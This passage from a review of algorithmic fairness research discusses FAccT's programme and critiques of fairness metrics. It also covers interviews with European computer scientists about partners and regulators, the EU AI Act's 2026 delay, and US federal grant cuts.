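Voters also acknowledged that the conference leans towards the United States and the West. A majority thought it did well at respectful exchange between disciplines, which sounds more positive than some of the written answers to Laufer and colleagues. The two groups of respondents are too small and self-selected to show whether relations between disciplines have improved. The 128 voters equal 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel, the same rate as in the earlier survey. Someone with several devices could have voted more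 than once.

### The programme from 2024 to 2026

According to Silva, FAccT's proceedings grew from 70 papers in 2020 to 206 in 2025. The acceptance rate also rose, from 24.1% in 2024 to 26.8% in 2025, according to the programme chairs of FAccT (2025). It reached 33% in 2026. That year's chairs attribute the latest increase to good submissions and to a new procedure that lets authors revise a promising paper before the final decision. They accepted 109 papers immediately and another 216 after revision.

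The organisers want the conference to be a "big tent", and the call for papers for the 2025 meeting has a longer list of welcome subjects (FAccT, 2024). FAccT also lets authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, to help people from law, policy, the humanities and the social sciences. In 2025, only 11 of the 218 accepted papers were presented this way.

The programme chairs of FAccT give the main focus of each paper accepted in 2026, as chosen by its authors.

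| Main focus | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

These categories differ from the labels Laufer and colleagues used, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend in fairness research. "Evaluations" could include a new fairness metric, an audit of a hiring tool or a test of a chatbot. Law seems to have stayed at about a tenth of the programme, despite the earlier complaint that researchers neglected regulation.

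Activists and others from outside universities still take part mainly through a separate track called CRAFT, which FAccT describes as a bridge to journalism, organising, art and advocacy. Young and colleagues had asked the organisers to bring CRAFT into the main programme because they thought keeping it separate marginalised critical voices.

Nobody seems to have counted FAccT's papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, so the size of the shift towards it is unknown. The conference has published work on the subject since at least 2021, when the paper on large language models that led to Gebru's dispute with Google appeared there. Dudy and colleagues cite more recent examples, including a 2024 paper on using public input to align a language model and a 2025 paper on designing one for journalism.

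AI safety, a neighbouring field concerned with misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems, has grown rapidly as these models have spread. Across Silva's ten conferences, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking the 1,213 on ethics. FAccT, AIES and EAAMO together published only 63 safety papers in six years. The count uses a narrow definition of safety and leaves out most research on reliability.

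Few researchers seem to collaborate across the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, including FAccT, and report that 83% of collaborations stay within one field. However, they sorted papers by keywords, and 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the two groups may be less sharply divided than the 83% figure suggests.

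Generative AI has also changed how people write for the conference. For 2026, FAccT (2025) required every author to state whether and how they had used generative AI, and prohibited papers written entirely by it. The programme chairs reported that some reviewers suspected undisclosed violations and had to spend time enforcing the policy instead of engaging with the substance of the papers.

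## What critics ask of computer scientists

Critics of fair AI often complain about how computer scientists think, but most of their arguments imply something a laboratory could do or refuse to do. Some requests take little effort, such as stating which settings a method suits. Others would require computer scientists to spend months in courthouses or to drop a project before starting it. The critics disagree about whether the field needs better methods or a different goal.

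### Five abstraction traps

Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a black box, defined only by its inputs and outputs. This habit, called abstraction, lets programmers reuse code. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness researchers do the same with courts and employers, and so leave out the people who determine whether a decision is fair. They describe five "traps" that result. Two of the five researchers, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had co-written a paper that the group criticizes as an example.

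Critics advise laboratories to ask first whether they should build anything. The solutionism trap is the failure to see that the best answer may not involve technology. Suppose a county wants to jail fewer people before trial. A team that starts by designing a risk score will compare it with other risk scores, and may never compare it with a policy of releasing everyone charged with a nonviolent offence. Avoiding the trap means studying the court beforehand and being willing to abandon the project. Where the law already requires a risk assessment tool, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing, researchers can go straight to the remaining traps.

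The ripple effect trap concerns how people change their behaviour once a tool arrives. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants who guess the question's purpose have a reason to lie, and a model built on the assumption of honest answers will then misjudge people. Organisations change too. The sociologist Steve Barley found that new CT scanners became a weapon in an existing power struggle between radiologists and technicians. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies and "what if" exercises, such as asking what would happen if a county introduced a tool to release more defendants and a new government later used it to detain them.

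A laboratory falls into the formalism trap when it assumes that a formula captures everything people mean by fairness. The paper by Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had turned the American 80% rule on selection rates into a measure of "disparate impact", the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others. In law, however, showing a ratio below 80% is only the first of three steps. The employer can reply that the test is job-related and necessary, and the applicant can then point to an equally effective, less discriminatory test that the employer refused to use. A laboratory that reports the ratio could cover more of this process by building a model whose workings people can follow and helping the court set up a procedure for contesting a score.

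Researchers fall into the portability trap when they move a method to a new setting where its assumptions don't hold. The same algorithm can predict loan defaults, reoffending or poor performance at work, and programmers admire reusable code. But a fairness method depends on assumptions about the world, such as that the records are accurate, or that two groups are equally capable despite what the records show. Either assumption may hold for one employer but not in a courtroom, or in one court but not another. Selbst and colleagues compare this to French generators that failed in West Africa because their designers had not considered how villagers would share and pay for electricity. They ask researchers to describe the intended use of their code and to assume that borrowed code needs changes.

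Even people who know about this trap find it hard to avoid. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* includes a chart that helps developers choose a metric by context, partly to prevent careless borrowing. The paper warns that the chart may be too prescriptive, and that nobody should apply a fairness metric from one culture in another without asking the members of that culture.

The framing trap is the failure to model everyone who affects the outcome. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 70 of 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges overrule it and detain 5 of those 70 people in one group and 20 in the other, the court releases 65 and 50. The developers' guarantee of equal treatment then holds for the recommendations but not for the defendants. To avoid the trap, developers need to model how judges respond, which means observing them or obtaining their records.

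Narayanan cites a similar case in Kentucky, where Megan Stevenson found that risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties eased their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within each county, the two groups gained about equally. An analysis of the scores alone could not have revealed this pattern.

Selbst and colleagues don't expect every laboratory to do all of this. They accept that including every relevant person and institution would make a model useless, and suggest adding at least one social element to the technical ones. Researchers without access to a court can still state the limits of their results. De Troya and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that passing knowledge between disciplines always involves abstraction. A laboratory therefore has to choose which details to leave out, and Selbst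 and colleagues offer no general rule for that choice. They argue from examples and earlier studies of technology, so it remains untested whether laboratories that follow their checklist produce fairer outcomes.

### The defence of formal definitions

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists reply that vague language has dangers of its own. *Formalizing Fairness*, a news article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, quotes several members of a research group on the theory of algorithmic fairness. The group's director, Omer Reingold, compares fairness to secrecy. Cryptographers found that "secret" could have many formal definitions, and once they had written these down, they could prove which ones a system met. Without a definition, a company can call its software fair and nobody can show that the claim is false.

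Katrina Ligett, another member, explains that fairness is harder to define than privacy. Researchers can measure one person's privacy without knowing how a system handles anyone else's data, but whether a lender has treated an applicant unfairly may depend on how it treated other applicants. A useful definition must also capture what experts in law, ethics and philosophy mean by fairness, so Ligett works with legal scholars. She admits that these conversations are difficult because lawyers rarely have a mathematical definition to compare with hers. She thinks the subject's disorder attracts people who like to impose order with mathematics. Selbst and colleagues warn against roughly this temptation.

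Cynthia Dwork accepts that fairness depends on context. She has said that discrimination makes sense in advertisements for hair products but is "completely illegal" in those for financial products. Her 2011 framework leaves the measure of similarity open to public discussion and "continual refinement" (quoted by Benbouzid). This answers part of the worry that writing a contested idea into code fixes it in place, because people who disagree about a lending rule can at least point to the pair of applicants they would treat differently. The approach works only if the lender publishes the measure and changes it when people object.

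A definition can also expose a hidden disagreement. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, imagines two medical algorithms, one that is 40% accurate for both Black and white patients and another that is 60% accurate for Black patients and 80% accurate for white patients. Anyone who defines fairness as equal accuracy must call the first one fairer, although it serves both groups worse. Many people who liked the definition will then want to revise it, and those who still prefer the first algorithm will have to explain why. The dispute over COMPAS became clearer in the same way when researchers proved that its two sides wanted incompatible things. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* adds that, without a formal theory, optimists can always find a contrived reason to call an algorithm unbiased, while pessimists can demand that it satisfy contradictory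 measures.

The defence is convincing for disagreements about outcomes, which these formulas describe, but weaker for disagreements about procedure, such as whether a defendant should be able to question a score. Aaron Roth, another member of the theory group, suggests a partial remedy that would take laboratories almost no effort. He is uneasy about using the word "fairness" for narrow measurements within an algorithm, and expects researchers to talk more precisely about particular technical disparities. A paper that claimed only to reduce a gap in error rates would be less likely to mislead a buyer.

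Critics can also ask for both better formulas and more attention to society without contradicting themselves. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (2025) calls for measures that can handle several sensitive characteristics at once, and adds that equations cannot solve real problems if researchers ignore their social meaning.

### Algorithmic reparation

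Some critics reject the goal of equal treatment itself. Davis, Williams and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic reparation*, propose that algorithms should deliberately favour people whom society has disadvantaged. The three are two sociologists and a computer scientist, and their argument has five main premises:

1. Machine learning is social. Its data come from people, and people live in an unequal society, so models tend to reproduce that inequality.
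2. No neutral option exists. Any distribution of jobs, loans or prison sentences leaves inequality as it was, worsens it or reduces it. Automated decisions tend to entrench it, because they look objective and are hard to inspect or undo.
3. Existing fairness methods assume that society mostly rewards merit, and that biased individuals and faulty statistics cause the exceptions. Davis and her co-authors call this "algorithmic idealism".
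4. Forms of disadvantage combine. A Black woman's position is more than the sum of what affects Black people and what affects women, so a remedy has to consider such combinations.
5. Whoever builds these systems has a moral duty to reduce inequality. Reparation usually means that an identifiable wrongdoer compensates an identifiable victim. Davis and her co-authors drop this requirement because structural harm seldom has a single culprit.

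They conclude that a designer should give more to people who have had less, and should not use machine learning where this is impossible. Their main example is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. The tool ignored applicants' gender but learned from ten years of the company's employment data, which was mostly about men, so it marked down graduates of women's colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned it. A reparative version would record gender and raise the scores of women, transgender and non-binary applicants, with further adjustments for race, age and disability. In criminal justice, a designer might require a higher risk score before a court treats a Black defendant as dangerous, to offset heavier policing.

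The first two premises are fairly easy to accept, and many fairness researchers do. The argument depends mostly on the third, which the examples support less well. Amazon's tool relied on hiding gender, an approach that the Pisa group had shown to be inadequate in 2008. COMPAS, the other main case, failed the error-rate test that ProPublica applied. Neither case shows what happens when a system meets one of the field's better criteria. *Algorithmic Reparation* also leaves out causal methods, on the grounds that few organisations used them.

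The fifth premise raises the question of who pays. An extra job offer clearly benefits the person who receives it, but an extra loan may not. In the earlier loan example, approving half of Group B means lending to at least 30 people who will not repay, and defaulting could leave them worse off. A grant or subsidy might help them more, but changing the model does not provide the money for one.

Davis and her co-authors acknowledge other obstacles. Laws often forbid organisations to collect data on race or gender, or to use it in decisions about jobs, loans or criminal sentences. Davis and her co-authors also expect resistance like the backlash against affirmative action. They note that universities reward work within a single discipline, and that computer scientists and social scientists have unequal pay and power.

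The critics' practical requests are more modest than the theory. They ask computer scientists to involve archivists and museum curators, who are trained to decide what a collection should contain, in assembling training data, and to design systems with the people those systems will affect. They cite Data for Black Lives, an activist network that has reportedly taught former prisoners data science so they can help reform criminal justice. Technical work also remains, and one of the three critics was developing tools to find the decisions that would most reduce inequality.

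### Studying power instead of bias

Another group of critics wants researchers to study the organisations that commission AI systems. Weinberg (2022) defines power as the ability to shape how other people live, and says it works through institutions and accepted ways of knowing as well as through individuals. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that calling a problem "bias" hides this power by making the problem look like a fault in the data.

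Miceli and colleagues start with Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015 the company's algorithm rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous people in North America and cancelled their accounts. They argue that a researcher looking for bias will add more Indigenous names to the training data, while one studying power will ask who decides what counts as a real name and whether Facebook needs the policy at all. They make the same point about facial analysis. One audit found that commercial systems misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 44 times as often as that of lighter-skinned men. More varied photographs could reduce the gap, but better facial recognition could also make it easier for police to monitor Black people.

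Their most specific complaint concerns the workers who label training data. Many computer scientists treat these workers' opinions as a source of error and design methods to filter them out. Miceli and colleagues interviewed some of the workers in Latin America. One was a retired Venezuelan whose monthly pension was worth about one US dollar, and workers in Argentina earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour. These workers follow the client's instructions because a platform can ban them if they don't. Crude labels may therefore result from the instructions, in which case filtering out workers' opinions will not correct the labels.

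Miceli and colleagues propose three lines of research: who the data workers are and how they work, who orders the data and why, and how to document these relations as well as a dataset's contents. They call this "studying up", after the anthropologist Laura Nader, who urged her colleagues to study elites as well as the poor. In *Studying up* (2020), Barabas, Doyle and colleagues had already asked fairness researchers to do this and to examine the political economy of their own work. Miceli and colleagues summarise the change of focus with a question from the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri: "how is AI shifting power?"

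A laboratory could start by publishing the instructions it gives to its own labellers. Studying a company's instructions is harder, because clients often treat them as trade secrets and regard documentation as an expensive extra. Many fairness researchers, however, reuse court, census or bank records, which clerks and officials produced years ago for other purposes. Asking who defined the categories still makes sense for those records, but the labellers' working conditions are less relevant.

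Miceli and colleagues accept that reducing bias can sometimes prevent harm. Their deeper worry, taken from Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, is that working on bias diverts attention from whether anyone should build the system. Rediet Abebe and colleagues partly answered this in 2020, writing that "Computing can foreground long-standing social problems in a new way". Narayanan, who quotes this line, adds that bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of scattered human decisions, so a finding about an algorithm can bring old inequalities into the news. He thinks it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

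At least one organisation has both measured a system's errors and opposed the system's use. According to Davis and her co-authors, the Algorithmic Justice League's audits led several companies to make facial analysis more accurate for darker-skinned women. The group also campaigned against any police use of facial recognition, and several companies and legislatures then suspended it.

### Fairness as a property of institutions

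Selbst and colleagues had already called it a "category error" to describe a technical tool as fair or unfair apart from its social setting. Narayanan develops this into a case against much of the field. He says the question of whether an algorithm can be fair has two meanings. It can be about the algorithm's statistical properties, in which case the answer is of little use for understanding what happens to people, or about the whole system of decisions, in which case nobody can answer it by examining the algorithm.

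He supports this with a thought experiment about COMPAS. If ProPublica had found no racial disparity, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants cannot challenge. A metric that compares groups would miss both objections, because the court would be treating both groups equally badly.

His second example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one product gave the same candidate a much higher score. Software that scored people at random would select about equal shares of every group and pass an audit of selection rates, but applicants would still have to perform for a machine that didn't measure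 their abilities. Employers use such tools mainly to hire people such as shop and call-centre workers, so the burden falls on people with lower incomes, and a metric confined to one system would not capture this either.

Narayanan then explains why so many problems persist. Some disparities are symptoms of a failing institution. In other cases people have no way to appeal, as in the Dutch welfare-fraud scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Other problems are political questions. In 2016, white residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks voters and public debate should settle how far a company must make up for centuries of segregation, and that no fairness metric can settle this question.

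His own evidence suggests a weaker conclusion than "category error". He credits pressure over discrimination with changes to Facebook's advertising system and to a risk tool used by British police. If a statistical disparity can lead to a useful repair, people can learn something about the institution from it, even if they can't learn enough. His textbook with Barocas and Hardt took roughly this view, treating metrics as diagnostics that might reveal discrimination and warning against using them as constraints to satisfy.

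One task for computer scientists is to help organisations state their goals. In organ allocation, for example, doctors may want to save the most years of life but also to give some weight to who deserves an organ. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials discover such preferences only by comparing actual policies. Narayanan therefore suggests discussing values while building models, so that people can see what each choice would do before committing to it.

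Critics also ask computer scientists to compare a better prediction with other uses of the money. For example, a welfare office might have $100,000 for grants of $1,000, and half of its applicants might be in severe need. If it picks at random, it makes 100 grants, and about 50 reach people in severe need. If it spends $20,000 on a model, it can make only 80 grants, and more than 62.5% of them must reach people in severe need for the model to do better. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving the prediction.

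Researchers could also help decide how much risk justifies a harsh decision. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detaining them. Others could study how people and software work together. In one study, 10% of judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently by using information it lacked.

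Narayanan's most ambitious proposal is a "street-level algorithm", which would explain a decision, correct wrong records and pass unusual cases to a person. In August 2025 he judged that this was still some way off, partly because the language models of the time could be manipulated. The agenda as a whole relies on mathematics and experiment as much as current fairness research does, but would need more data from inside organisations.

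### Where the demands conflict

Some of these demands conflict, so a laboratory could not meet them all even with unlimited money. Davis and her co-authors want to write a preference for disadvantaged groups into the software. Selbst and colleagues object to writing any contested idea of fairness into code without a transparent public process, and Narayanan wants voters to decide how much redress people are owed. A designer could reconcile these views only where the public had already chosen reparation.

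Reparation also requires detailed records of race, gender and disability. Miceli and colleagues warn that the search for more diverse data increases surveillance, often of the same groups. Working with affected people can conflict with the advice to abandon a project, because a community may want a tool researchers consider harmful, or reject one they consider useful. A method tailored to one court is harder for other laboratories to reuse and test.

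The table sorts the main requests by what they would cost a laboratory.

| Cost | Request | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| New reading | Learn the law behind a metric and state where a method applies | Selbst and colleagues |
| New methods | Model how officials respond to scores; compare prediction with other uses of the money | Selbst and colleagues; Narayanan |
| New partners | Design systems with affected people; study data workers and their clients | Davis and colleagues; Miceli and colleagues |
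| New staff | Bring in curators to choose data and social scientists to do fieldwork | Davis and colleagues; Miceli and colleagues |
| Giving up a project | Stop if another policy would work better, or if the system cannot reduce inequality | Selbst and colleagues; Davis and colleagues |

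## What makes a fairness problem doable, and for whom

Much of what critics ask for depends on people and organisations that a computer scientist does not control, such as the bank that owns the records or the official who approves the grant. The American sociologist Joan Fujimura studied this kind of dependence in cancer research, and argued in a 1987 article that scientists can solve a problem only if they also manage to organise the work around it. Fahimi and colleagues use her theory to explain why computer scientists working on fair AI find it hard to do what socially oriented critics ask.

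### Fujimura's three levels of work

Fujimura calls a problem "doable" when a researcher has aligned three levels of work. The smallest is the experiment, a set of tasks such as training a model and comparing its error rates. The next is the laboratory where experiments take place, with its staff, equipment and budget. The largest is the surrounding social world of people and organizations whose interests bear on the problem, including other scientists, funders, partner companies and regulators.

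The three levels have to fit together at the same time. A laboratory might design a good test of whether refused loan applicants understand why they were refused, and have a skilled person to run it, but it still needs a bank to put it in touch with the applicants. A willing bank is of little use if the only person who can conduct interviews leaves.

Fujimura also distinguished two kinds of work. Production work is the research itself, such as running experiments, analysing data and thinking about the results. Articulation work is the planning, coordinating and adjusting that makes the research possible, or "work to make work work". A paper on the loan study would report what the applicants understood. It would probably not mention six months of negotiation over access to them, so readers might underestimate the work needed to repeat the study.

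According to Fujimura, spare resources and a clear division of labour reduce articulation work. The resources include time, skills and staff as well as money. A laboratory that can pay someone for an extra two months can wait for a late dataset that may otherwise end the project. A clear division of labour helps because people who know their tasks do not have to keep negotiating over them. Uncertainty increases articulation work because researchers who cannot plan have to reorganise as they go. They often tinker, adapting a method to whatever they have at hand.

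A year later, Fujimura (1988) described a "package" that had become important in cancer research. It combined the theory that certain genes can turn normal cells cancerous with the recombinant DNA techniques needed to test it. A laboratory that adopted the package had a supply of questions and a way to answer them. Fairness metrics offer something similar. A computer scientist who combines a metric with a public dataset and an ordinary learning algorithm has a question, a method and a result that other laboratories can compare with their own. Fahimi and colleagues also use the word "package" for software toolkits that collect many metrics and correction methods.

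The social world can change too. In *Crafting Science*, her later book on the same research, Fujimura describes science as an endless series of negotiations that reshape theories, technologies and practices together. A problem may become doable because people outside the laboratory have changed their minds, as happened when computer scientists stopped dismissing fairness.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to test, because in hindsight any completed project will look well aligned and any abandoned one misaligned. A test would have to identify the obstacles before the outcome was known, or compare similar projects that succeeded and failed. The theory is more useful for suggesting where obstacles might arise.

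### A doctoral student's user study

Fahimi and colleagues illustrate the theory with a hypothetical doctoral student in a computer-science laboratory. The student has built software that explains a model's predictions and wants to find out whether people understand the explanations. A user-research expert in another laboratory might help. The table sorts the student's needs by level.

| Level | What the student needs | What can go wrong |
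|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A study design, participants, a recorder and transcription software | Participants drop out before the end |
| Laboratory | Training in user research and a supervisor's support | No course runs that semester, or the supervisor has no time |
| Social world | A willing outside expert, and peers who accept user studies as evidence | The expert sees no value in the study |

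Most of these setbacks delay the study without ending it. The student can recruit more participants, wait for the next course or write a more persuasive proposal for the supervisor. This is all articulation work, which doesn't itself produce findings. A failure in the social world is more serious, because if other computer scientists did not accept user studies as a way to judge explanations, the student could complete every task and still have nothing to publish.

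In the example, computer scientists do accept such studies, and they already know the explanation technique the student uses. Using a familiar technique makes the study easier to publish but narrows what the student can learn. People refused a loan might prefer talking to a bank employee to any automatic explanation, and a study of one technique could easily miss this.

The study would become much harder if the student wanted to test the explanations on people whom a real bank had refused. The bank's managers would have to agree, and its lawyers, the university's ethics board, the supervisor and the outside expert might have to as well. If all five were needed and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of getting every approval would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A student who tests a new metric on a public dataset may need only the supervisor's agreement. A project that needs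 many parties to agree is therefore much more likely to fail, even when each is likely to say yes.

### Ten interviews and 450 papers

In 2022, Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten computer scientists from different laboratories. All had a doctorate in computer science and worked at least partly on fairness. Seven were full professors, one was an associate professor and two were senior researchers. Four worked in Germany, two in the United Kingdom, and one each in Belgium, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands. The two women were both professors in Germany.

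The interviewers spoke with people by video and invited them to tell stories from their working lives instead of working through a fixed questionnaire. The team then applied hundreds of initial labels to passages in the transcripts and merged these into broader themes over many rounds of discussion.

The team's map of the interviewees' 450 papers features data mining and web conferences prominently, and its subjects include eye tracking and sentiment analysis (the automatic detection of opinions in text). The map therefore covers the interviewees' wider careers, and several of them said fairness was not their main subject. It is good evidence that they publish mostly as computer scientists, but weak evidence about where they send their work on fairness. It shows only the twenty most common venues, so it could leave out an occasional paper at FAccT.

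Most of the interviewees collaborated in NoBIAS, the EU project that funded the study, which could have affected the results in either direction. People who join a project with interdisciplinary aims are probably more open to social research than most computer scientists, so their difficulties may be milder than usual. But some of those difficulties may come from the way EU projects operate, and researchers with other funding might not face them. Fahimi and colleagues had also noticed beforehand that computer science dominated the project's results, which was partly why they did the study.

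Principal investigators, who lead projects and are responsible for their funding and staff, are also likely to notice organisational problems more than the students who run the experiments do. The interviews included no comparison group from another branch of computer science, so they cannot show that fairness research takes more articulation work than other research. Fahimi and colleagues accept that the concept of articulation work applies to research in general.

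The interviewees described other computer scientists, project partners and regulators as especially important outside groups. The study included no interviews with partners or regulators, so the account of their demands below relies on what the computer scientists believed.

### What other computer scientists reward

Other computer scientists at first resisted fairness as a subject, then came to accept it, but mainly in the form of metrics and computational methods. Fahimi and colleagues point out that a metric is easy to store, share and compare. A laboratory in Pisa can publish a formula, and one in Hanover can quickly apply it to its own model. Findings from a long stay in a bank's lending department are harder to reuse, because another team would have to know a lot about that department.

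Metrics also help with the other two groups. A company can ask a laboratory to build a particular metric into its software, and may later use the results to show a regulator that the software meets a standard. A researcher who develops a metric can therefore satisfy peers and partners with much the same work. Fahimi and colleagues warn that this convenience may lead people to judge fairness only by what the metrics capture.

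Peers have become more interested in socially oriented research, but the interviewees were unsure what it involves in practice. A doctoral student asked to halve the gap between two error rates knows what to do and when the work is finished, but one asked to take society into account has to work out a task first and then persuade reviewers that it was the right one.

### What banks and insurers want

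Fairness research needs information about people, which other organisations usually hold. Among private partners, interviewees most often mentioned banks, credit agencies and insurance companies. Public partners included hospitals, police forces and broadcasters. Both groups supplied data, models, money and practical problems.

The interviewees valued these partnerships highly. An Italian professor was proud of a "real project", which he contrasted with theoretical laboratory work. A senior researcher in Greece said that when he was young, partners had seen ethics as "an afterthought and a necessary evil", but now they saw it as the first thing to consider. But others thought companies used fairness to look responsible and so gain a competitive advantage.

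The Italian professor also gave the clearest example of how a partner can limit research. His team was developing a fair credit-scoring model with a bank. In theory, the team could have built several models to predict default over different periods, such as six months or a year, and let users choose among them. But the bank's budget could not cover building and maintaining them all.

Fahimi and colleagues present this as money restricting research, but it may also have affected who got a loan. Suppose one borrower misses payments in the third month and then catches up, while another pays on time for eight months and then defaults. A model trained on the first six months could count the second borrower as a success, while one trained on a full year would count the same borrower as a failure. If each pattern is more common in a different group, the choice of period will change the measured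 gap between those groups. The maintenance budget would then help settle a question that fairness researchers regard as one of values.

The bank's choice may have been reasonable, since every extra model needs testing, documentation and staff. The professor does not say whether the bank knew that this choice might affect fairness. The example shows how an ordinary business decision can define a research problem without anyone intending it to.

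A Dutch professor worked with an insurance company on risk models. As far as he could tell, the company did not think its existing practice was unfair. It wanted to be ready in case a law required fairness measures, and even to "steer the discussion" about that law. The Italian professor saw a similar motive in his partners and compared the situation with privacy, which he said nobody had cared about twenty years earlier, before regulations arrived. Fahimi and colleagues also cite a 2023 news report that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI rules.

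A company that expects a law on fairness has reason to pay for fairness research, but it is likely to want research that matches what the law will require. Its laboratory's agenda can therefore depend on a law that is still being written. If the law requires a statistical test, for example, the company may have little interest in studying why so few people in one neighbourhood can repay a loan.

### What researchers hoped regulators would do

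Most of the interviewees looked forward to regulation. One interviewee at a German laboratory wanted standards as "common ground where you can stand on". The Italian professor suggested that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards for industry, should control and audit AI development. He also wanted people harmed by AI systems to receive compensation and have a way to report their cases.

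An agreed standard would reduce uncertainty for a laboratory, because researchers and partners would no longer have to define fairness for each project. A reporting system could create new problems to study by revealing complaints that existing metrics miss. It would also help refused applicants more directly than a metric would, but a laboratory could not set it up alone.

EU institutions already paid for much of the interviewees' research, and researchers expected them to become project partners as well. In 2022, though, the interviewees heard about future regulation mostly from companies that were preparing for it and had an interest in its contents.

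### The EU AI Act at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act was still a proposal at the time of the interviews. It became law in 2024, and the European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among its "high-risk" uses. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric. It exempts AI built solely for scientific research, so it affects university laboratories mainly through their partners.

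The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

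One reason for the delay was that the standards the interviewees had hoped for were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standards matter to companies because regulators presume that a high-risk system that conforms to an official standard also complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

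The first of these standards came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. It covers quality management, the internal procedures of organisations that provide AI systems. It may require a company to check for bias more systematically, but it is unlikely to specify which gap between two groups is acceptable. More than four years after the interviews, a laboratory and its partner still have to decide that for themselves.

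Banks in the EU welcomed the delay in the AI Act, as Clancy reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). Raposo (2026), however, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and have mainly given Brussels more time. She objects to the Act because she thinks it demands too much of high-risk systems, a complaint most fairness researchers would not make.

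If companies fund fairness research mainly to prepare for a law, as two of the interviewees believed, a later deadline could reduce their interest for a while. It could also give them time for more careful work. No study has yet shown which is happening.

Under the amended Act, a credit model that a private bank puts into use before December 2027 will fall under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. This gives the bank a reason to launch the model early and then leave the design alone. A researcher who proposes rebuilding the model to make it fairer may therefore also be asking the bank to take on new legal duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

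The amendment also made it easier for companies to check for discrimination. To compare outcomes by ethnicity, a company has to know people's ethnicity, which EU data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI, but it does not require anyone to run these checks. Those who use the data must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive records once they have corrected the bias.

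The law's conditions may make this kind of fairness problem more doable for companies than for the independent researchers who might check their conclusions. Other parties must not receive or access the sensitive data. A bank could check its own loans by ethnicity, but it does not seem able to use this permission to give a university the records. The university would need another legal basis, or would have to send the bank its method and rely on the results the bank returned.

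### Federal research money in the United States

All the interviewees were in Europe, where public funders were paying more attention to ethics. In the United States, recent federal policy has made grants for research on inequality less secure. In 2026 federal agencies admitted that they had used keywords to screen and end more than a thousand research grants at the University of California (Zinshteyn, *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions*, 2026). The keywords concerned diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19.

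Many university computer scientists depend on the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration created to cut spending, initiated terminations of NSF grants. The White House also flagged awards to cut.

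The advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation reports in *How the National Science Foundation is Closing the Door on Opportunity* that the NSF has also rescinded its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers institutions receiving federal money. It says the agency ended education grants focused on equity, and others meant to bring more people from underrepresented groups into science.

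Federal money for science is still available. The NSF has announced 12 funding calls worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational research, including research inspired by practical uses. Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the agency's standing in the executive branch has collapsed, but that the congressional committees that set its budget never stopped defending it. Universities still find it hard to plan. Garisto (2026) reported in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* that the NSF might be limiting money to certain universities for unclear reasons.

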